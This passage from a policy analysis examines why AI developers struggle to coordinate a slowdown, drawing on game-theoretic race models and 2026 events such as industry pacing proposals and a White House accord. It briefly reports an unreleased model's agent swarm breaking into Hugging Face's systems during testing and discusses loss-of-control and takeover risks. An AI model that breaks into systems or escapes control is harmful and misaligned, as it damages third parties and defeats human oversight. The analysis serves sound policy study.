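The last difficulty is that outsiders do better than members. In Barrett's example with five countries, the only stable treaty has two members, which each get a payoff of 2, while the three outsiders each get 6. An outsider that joined would get 5, and a member that left would end the treaty and get 0, so no country changes its position. Each country would prefer that others sign the treaty. AI developers have a similar incentive to let others hold back. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone loses most of its chance of the prize to its rivals.

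A treaty can counter free riding by taking effect only once a certain number of countries have joined. If every country must join, none can get the treaty's benefits without joining, but any one of them can block the agreement. Barrett's analysis suggests that such a clause deters holdouts only when the other countries really would be better off abandoning the treaty than going ahead without the holdout.

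### Does a shared catastrophe change the answer?

The best reason to think that AI developers could do better than price cartels is that a developer that speeds up also endangers itself, whereas a firm that cheats on a cartel has only retaliation to fear. Above the upper border in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing needs no threat of retaliation, because each firm keeps to the pace of safety whatever the other has done. This self-protective motive doesn't obviously weaken as the group grows. Each member of a ten-firm cartel gets only a tenth of the profit from cooperating, but a company with a tenth of the market can still lose everything it has in a disaster.

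One developer's restraint may prevent less of the danger when there are many others. A leader that slows down can keep the world safe only until the next developer catches up. If developing safely means going at half speed, a leader with a two-month lead can do so for four months before a rival at full speed catches up. If another developer is already level, the leader gains no time by slowing down alone. The leading American developers are only about two months apart, and more contenders usually means a smaller gap at the top. If the two-firm model's logic also applies to larger groups, fear of disaster is a weaker reason for a single company to hold back when it has many competitors, though it is still a good reason to want an agreement.

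A larger group is also more likely to include a developer that thinks the danger is small. In the invented example, a developer races if it estimates the hazard at 3 percent a year, even if its rivals estimate it at 15 percent.

Finally, a threat to retaliate is less believable when retaliating means joining a dangerous race. A cartel that starts a price war gives up some profit, but developers who punish a breach by racing risk the disaster they wanted to avoid. The more they fear that disaster, the more they will be tempted to ignore the breach. A penalty that falls only on the offender avoids this problem. For example, Ivaldi and colleagues describe a European court case about shipping companies accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete directly with a single company. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members work in a similar way, since countries can impose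 them without producing more of the banned chemicals.

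## The attempts to slow frontier AI in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI developers said publicly, within nine hours of one another, that they should slow down. By early December OpenAI had paused some of its training, Anthropic had postponed a training run, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but they had not agreed on any common limit on speed. This is roughly what we would expect from the models described earlier when several companies fear a danger and none can bind the others. These events show which of the expected obstacles got in the way, though a few months in one industry can't confirm a theory.

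### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

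A reasonable argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's system protect the public much less if anyone can already use a rival's unprotected system to plan a cyberattack. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because each developer's system can escape whatever other developers have done.

As with triggers, each additional rival makes it more likely that at least one will give a developer grounds to use the clause. If every developer adopted a similar clause, one careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry, and each company could truthfully say it had added little to the risk.

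In May, OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic made a promise with the opposite condition in June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes it as a promise to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls it a pledge "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." The condition protects Anthropic from falling behind for nothing, and in a stag hunt such a promise could help build trust. But it works like a treaty that takes effect only if every country signs, so each added rival makes a slowdown under it less likely.

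### A sudden agreement in September

OpenAI slowed some of its work before any agreement was in place. During a test in the summer, a swarm of AI agents running on one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, says that an upcoming model called Astra might also have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. A developer can therefore slow down alone once it has seen the danger in its own systems.

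On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. One reason he gave was the Hugging Face incident, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI progress had become much faster since about the summer, because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

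His word for the proposal was pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Training would continue. The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
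3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Each step needs the consent of more parties than the one before. One company can take the first step alone, but the second requires agreement among several competitors, and the third requires agreement among rival states.

The replies came quickly, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators.

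Musk soon qualified his support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse, but it wouldn't prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model. Rivals would also take longer to see one another's progress, which makes restraint harder to sustain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

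A company gives up little by voicing public support, so that support can't show whether the companies were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made a similar point that night when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the appeal was an election trick or a bid for regulatory capture (shaping regulation to suit the companies).

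### The governments' response

Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman answered indirectly by suggesting that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Trump had not changed his mind by the end of the month. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that he told the company leaders at the White House there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. Anyone who believes this will find it hard to justify waiting unless they can trust the other side completely.

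China's leaders were no more receptive. Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global rule-making. The essay gave them some grounds for this reading. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also backed limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He wanted China to cooperate, but he also wanted the United States to keep its lead in case China did not. As in Jervis's security dilemma, Chinese leaders could easily see the second aim as the real one.

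### Is a slowdown an illegal cartel?

On 18 September, six days after the essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

The complaint has some economic logic. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and a pact to improve products more slowly does that, whatever the motive. The developers would also save money by competing less. Gan's common rule doesn't account for what customers lose by waiting, but it also doesn't account for harm to outsiders, and preventing that harm is the main reason to want such a rule.

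Amodei had warned in his essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

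A company that slows down on its own runs much less legal risk than one that agrees with its rivals to do so. The law therefore leaves developers freest to slow down alone, which is the least effective option in the models. Still, the lawsuit didn't end cooperation between the companies, which signed a joint document at the White House eleven days later. In September, OpenAI also called for international standards to help solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

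### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The table draws on the passages quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* and on the analysis in National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

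| Subject | What each company promises | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons | Which results would be unacceptable |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | How much power the team has to stop a project |
| Outside auditor | Let an independent evaluator assess the controls | Who the auditors are and what they must test |
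| Board committee | Oversee the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | When the committee should intervene |
| Speed of development | Nothing | Everything |
| Enforcement | Nothing | Any penalty, and any agency to supervise compliance |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that Congress might later turn these steps into law. On 3 December they set deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027.

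Barrett's work on treaties helps explain why the companies reached this agreement so easily. Large groups tend to agree when an agreement requires little of them, and a company that already tests its models loses little by signing. Audits may still prevent accidents, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the framework in many ways a positive step. But Gan's model suggests that audits without a limit on speed leave the race unchanged. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

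Five of the ten developers counted earlier signed the agreement. The four Chinese companies did not, and neither did Amazon, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft among the others who attended without signing. Amazon's absence from the agreement may have seemed unimportant in September, when few people would have counted it among the frontier developers. Nine weeks later it released Ergo, the model that put it among the ten. An agreement among the leading developers can therefore become incomplete without anyone leaving it, because a company that did not sign can catch up.

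### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both returned to the subject on 30 November. Anthropic's announcement contained three steps that it had taken alone:

- It postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.
- It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could detect misuse better.
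- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. It would block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. It would also impose a longer version of the waiting rule, at first 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help build its successor. The wait is meant to keep humans involved in AI development and give them time to study each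 new model. Amodei still opposed a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

In OpenAI's statement, Altman and company president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". The company complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, which is the assurance problem of the stag hunt.

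#### A common measure of capability

A limit on capability needs a way to measure it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, in combination with other tests. If a model gives the correct next words the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity is better, and a developer can calculate it throughout training, long before release.

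The measure has weaknesses as the basis for a common rule. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on internal code that outsiders cannot examine. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

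Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. The two companies mainly disagree about who should decide. OpenAI would rely on standards agreed between developers, whereas Amodei wants a law. A law would bind American developers that refused to agree and would remove the antitrust problem.

### How much time the delay buys

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these steps would achieve. The first milestone in the table is AI that can do all AI research as well as the best humans, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

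| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The group expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

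The figure is so low mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research. During the delay, its staff and existing models can continue to look for better methods, prepare data and improve trained models. Much of that work would have been necessary anyway. The postponed run may also produce a better model than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

A waiting period affects progress differently from a single postponed run because it applies again to every new model. If a company builds four models in a row and uses each one to develop the next, a 14-day wait interrupts the process three times, for a total of six weeks. The estimated delay to the first milestone is shorter than six weeks because research continues with older models during each wait. But each wait also delays the feedback that makes progress accelerate, so a larger share of the waiting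 time is added to the milestone date than with a single postponed run.

These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay, and he calls the assumptions behind the 60-to-90-day estimate generous. They include a start in January 2027 and a wait after every small improvement. A rival could also reduce the effect. If another developer is two weeks behind Anthropic, a six-week delay at Anthropic alone postpones the frontier by two weeks at most.

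Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's commercial lead and still give the world only a few extra days.

### What the other developers did meanwhile

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Hassabis had endorsed pacing, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process that worried Amodei most. In China, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

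The two companies that slowed their training kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was available for independent testing by 17 November.

New products are weak evidence about restraint, because developers started work on them months earlier and a company could slow its research while selling finished products. We also cannot tell whether Anthropic's delay made its rivals more careful. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint can make the others more or less careful, and most of their response would not yet be visible.

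### Can outsiders check a private delay?

The blog Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one, so outsiders have only the company's word that it waited. The delay was also older than it seemed, because Anthropic had already told investors, in a filing for its stock-market listing on 26 October, that it had postponed a training run by more than a month. The blog nevertheless accepts that the company moved the date, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. Investor law has therefore provided some accidental verification, but only of what a company chooses to tell investors, and only for companies that sell shares to the public.

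Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as a solution to this problem, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that they can be independent. He writes that Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who has the same skills but earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. Supervisors inside banks have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that government backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

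The first results are mixed. METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as an example, reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published this shortly before the listing, though a finding of rapid progress could please investors as well as alarm regulators. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but it makes restraint harder to verify, since the facts that would prove a company is holding back are often facts its rivals could use.

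Even in his first essay, Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, so Karpf exaggerates when he writes that Amodei simply trusts the industry to regulate itself. In his second essay, Amodei went further and asked for mandatory testing by public agencies or licensed outsiders, with a power to block models. He and Karpf now agree that voluntary monitoring is not enough, though Karpf would not let AI companies shape the rules.

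### Did investors punish restraint?

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, although it had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. It had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record.

This is weak evidence that investors liked the decision. MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes that same day, and Tech Trenches points out that many funds then had to buy the shares. Investors may also have learned about the delay from the October filing. The rise does suggest that a modest delay doesn't drive investors away. A delay that made Anthropic fall behind the leading developers, or held up products it was about to sell, would be a harder test of this.

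Altman took the possible pressure more seriously. He postponed OpenAI's own listing because he thought it could do its safety work better as a private company. But Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who also want a return.

### Do the proposals protect incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks that regulating frontier developers would let the leading companies write the rules and then shut others out. He adds that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Karpf, whose politics are different, agrees with the first point. He observes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already doing much of the testing that it wanted the government to require of everyone.

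Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of safety, most clearly when it held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Mowshowitz quotes two further passages from the second essay that count against the charge. In them, Amodei wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a new law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. To avoid arbitrary and secret decisions by officials, Amodei proposed a defined administrative process for blocking models. This partly answers Le Pogam, but it doesn't explain who would choose the officials.

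How much a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. The cost of testing burdens small companies most and is minor for a developer that can spend billions on training a model. A waiting period is hardest on a developer that relies heavily on its newest models for research. Anthropic is such a developer, since Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code it adds to its systems. A limit that held every company to the same speed would suit Anthropic much better, because it would preserve the current order, with Anthropic in front.

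Even if the charge is true, the proposals are not necessarily unsafe. A rule that kept newcomers out would raise the incumbents' profits, but it would also reduce the number of developers able to start a race.

### Restraint without China

Lifland mainly objects that the proposals rely too much on the United States acting alone. He thinks it will take many years of slowdown before anyone can build superintelligent AI with high confidence that it is safe, and the American lead over China is far shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, which would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

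Amodei believes careful developers can make the risks very small, and he says little about international coordination in his second essay. He suggests other ways to preserve the US lead, including tighter export controls on chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States can take reasonable precautions without losing that lead.

Judging by Amodei's own figures, however, American restraint would probably gain less time than he hoped. He wanted "an extra year or two", but he says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Spreading the slowdown over a longer period doesn't help, since a year at half speed still uses up six months of the lead. Unless China slows down too, or the lead grows, the United States cannot gain more time than its initial lead. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat, because they would have less to copy, but nobody knows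 by how much.

During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could reduce the chance that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit how fast either country's companies develop AI.

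## Measures that reduce the number of starters or their reasons to race

If each of twenty actors has a 5 percent chance a year of starting a race, the chance that at least one does so is 64 percent. Halving the number of actors lowers it to 40 percent, and so does halving each actor's chance. Doing both lowers it to 22 percent. But a measure that reduces one of these factors can increase the other. Suppose a government cut the number of actors from twenty to ten, and this alarmed the remaining ten so much that each became twice as likely to start a race. The chance of at least one starting a race would then be 65 percent, slightly higher than before.

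Some proposals would limit how many actors can build frontier AI. Others would reduce the benefit of winning the race or make each actor less likely to hurry. The most ambitious would bind every developer.

### Controls on chips, training and model weights

Frontier AI needs thousands of advanced chips that few companies can make, so a government that controls the supply can slow some developers or keep them out. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. The best chip Chinese companies may now buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

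Smuggling is widespread enough to undermine these controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that chips rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The US government responded on 16 November with a new rule, described in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). The rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and it adds licensing requirements for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

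Even a perfect ban on renting would probably have a modest effect. Based on the past trends described earlier, each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months to a lead, so if the Chinese companies lost a quarter of theirs, the American lead would grow by only a little over one month.

Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to do this, though he thought they were many years behind. If they succeed, the United States will lose its main means of slowing them down. And export controls do not reduce the number of developers in the United States.

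Licensing could limit the number of starters. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would all register with the government and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies to critics who call this a global panopticon by comparing the plan with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Makers and sellers of these medicines also have to register and admit inspectors, and a month's supply still costs $14. The comparison supports the claim that registration is cheap. It is weaker evidence that inspectors would find secret computing projects, because a government has many more ways to hide one than a pharmacist has to hide illegal sales.

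Data centres would also have to be very secure against cyberattack to pass inspection under Plan A. This would help protect model weights, which is necessary for the other controls to work. A single theft of weights can undo much of the benefit of keeping chips from a rival for years.

### What the nuclear precedent shows

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The number of countries able to start a nuclear war has stayed far below that and is nine today. One reason is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without the bomb promise not to acquire it and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get help with civilian nuclear power. Other reasons are that bombs are expensive and that many countries could rely on the protection of an ally that had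 them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes similar institutions for AI, but the comparison has several weaknesses. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which have few other uses, whereas the same AI chips can serve a hospital, an army and a company training a dangerous model. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls quickly, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also copy them without limit.

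An AI treaty would also require a different bargain from nuclear agreements. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that some nuclear agreements rest on rough equality, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If the winner of an AI race could gain a permanent monopoly, a leader might have no reason to accept equality. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons. A similar treaty for AI could keep newcomers out but leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google racing one another.

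### Combining the leading projects

A joint project would end the race among those who joined it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that developers in a single project could spend as much on safety as they thought right without fear that rivals would overtake them. Such a project would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests getting there in stages through a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partnership would have priority access to the most advanced chips. Companies outside it could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models, but the number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. A government might achieve the same reduction on its own. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*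 (2025) notes that a national project that took most of the available computing power would in practice prevent frontier training anywhere else in the country.

Neither plan includes China. An American project and a Chinese one would still be two contenders, and two close rivals are enough for a dangerous race in most of the models described earlier. Each might also have the full support of its government, which private companies lack.

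Companies could combine without waiting for governments. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, committed it to assist a careful rival that was close to success, typically one with a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The benefit of combining could be large, since going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points in Gan's main scenario.

But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success. The leading American developers are so evenly matched that it may never be clear which one the others should help, and each may believe it is the most careful. A promise to help a rival is also harder to keep once a company has raised billions of dollars from investors who expect it to win.

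### The danger of having too few developers

Whoever controls the only frontier project may gain enormous power over everyone else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies could gain such power through self-reinforcing advantages in data and computing power, and states through AI surveillance and automated government. It warns that this concentration of power would be nearly impossible to reverse.

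A single project also depends on a single judgement. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, one actor deciding for all was much safer than five who could each act alone, but less safe than a majority vote. That result assumed the decision-maker was unbiased, but the head of a project with no rivals and great power to gain may be biased.

Having several developers has other advantages. They can test one another's claims about safety and try different methods, so that one mistaken idea doesn't affect every system. Employees who think their company is reckless can work elsewhere, and customers can leave.

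Supporters of tight control reply that power is becoming concentrated anyway. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That is a good reason to prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early, as they propose, but a poor reason to build it through a joint project, which would also leave a few people in control.

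Suppose that merging all developers into one project lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20 to 12 percent, but created a 10 percent chance that the project's leaders would seize lasting power. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the merger would be a mistake. A joint project could reduce the risk of such a seizure by giving several governments a vote on each major step. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues oppose creating any regulatory system that could easily concentrate power in a few companies.

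### Making each developer less likely to start a race

Legal liability gives developers a reason for caution, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a launch has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would make risky developers pay before an accident, but insurers could not cover such a disaster either.

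Outside review adds a second judgement to the developer's own. Suppose each of the five actors in the earlier example also needs approval from its own reviewer, who makes independent errors of the same size. The harmful project then goes ahead 12 percent of the time instead of 58 percent, while a project as beneficial as that one is harmful still goes ahead more than 99 percent of the time. If each actor can ask three reviewers and needs only one to agree, the harmful project goes ahead 28 percent of the time. Review therefore works much better if developers cannot keep asking reviewers until one approves.

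According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the White House Accord leaves room for this because it names no common auditor. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment, criticises the Accord's wording. By law, CFIUS's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord's signers say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, so there is no commitment that a company could be shown to have broken.

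#### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have sometimes paused research without a law requiring it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that the new combinations might cause disease. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop this research until they could discuss the dangers together, so no laboratory had to decide alone whether the experiments were safe. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

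Pausing was easier for the scientists than it would be for AI developers. Their pause was short, and they expected to resume. Most of them worked at universities and lived on public grants, so a few months' delay cost them little money. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. AI developers who paused would have to answer to investors and customers, and they have no agreed test for when to resume. The precedent fits a brief pause over a specific danger, such as a new hacking ability, better than a slowdown lasting years.

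### When safety rules help and when they do harm

Rules that force developers to be careful are not always an improvement, even in theory. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studied a race much like the game that Fernández Domingos and Han later gave to human players. A careful developer moves at speed 1 and a careless one at speed s. A developer that is careless throughout has a probability p of losing everything it has earned. Successful strategies spread because other developers copy them.

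If the prize is large and close, two developers can be in one of three situations:

- When p is below 1 − 1/s, the developers choose to be careless, and they earn more on average than they would by being careful. A safety rule slows them down for too little benefit.
- When p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), both would do better if both were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. A safety rule helps here.
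- When p is above 1 − 1/(3s), carelessness is so risky that developers avoid it without a rule.

If careless developers are one and a half times as fast, the borders are 33 and 78 percent.

Rules are needed in more cases when there are more developers, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer who wins the race. The lower border of the range where rules are needed stays at 33 percent, but the same calculation puts the upper border at 94 percent with five developers and 98 percent with ten. Without a rule, fear of losing their own earnings therefore almost never makes developers careful.

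If the prize is far away, everyday earnings matter more than winning, and developers may be more careful than is good for them as a group. Han and his co-authors find that regulators should in that case encourage some risk-taking. A rule that suits a race for transformative AI could therefore do harm in a slow-moving field such as AI for reading medical scans.

The 33 percent border is too high for frontier AI, however, because the model counts only the developers' average earnings and leaves out harm to everyone else. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, the border would fall to 3 percent. The paper is right that a regulator has to know how large the risk is, but safety rules for a technology that endangers bystanders are worthwhile at much lower risks than the original model suggests.

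### Making victory worth less

Developers would have less reason to hurry if the winner had to share its gains. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI companies promise to give a large part of any extraordinary profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

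In that model, the clause lowers enmity (e), a developer's dislike of a rival's safe win, because the loser no longer sees the whole prize go to its rival. If the winner gives away a share τ, the developers act as though their enmity were

e′ = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

Here d measures how bad a developer thinks it is for the money to go to the chosen causes, from 0 (as good as winning it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The table gives the risk of disaster for e = 0.5, d = 0.2 and μ = 2, when every developer knows how capable the others are.

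| Share given away | Enmity after the clause | Risk with two developers | Risk with five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 45% |
| 50% | 0.28 | 13% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.06 | 3% | 7% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Companies might gain by signing the clause. If winning safely is worth 1, each developer can expect 0.58 without the clause when there are two developers, and only 0.33 when there are five. If they all promise to give everything away, each can expect 0.8, because no disaster occurs and they value the good causes highly. The clause becomes more attractive as the number of rivals grows, because each developer can expect less without it.

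A company that already leads may gain as well. Suppose everyone knows the leader is slightly ahead, and without the clause the leader would choose a safety level of 0.4. If all the developers promise 65 percent of the prize, the leader can choose complete safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to abandon the clause once they learned who was ahead.

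In their version, the clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so a single company can block it. A winner might also become powerful enough to ignore the courts and keep the money. In the model, a winner can divide the prize, but a developer that wants to shape the future, or a state that wants military superiority, cannot satisfy its rivals by giving money to charity.

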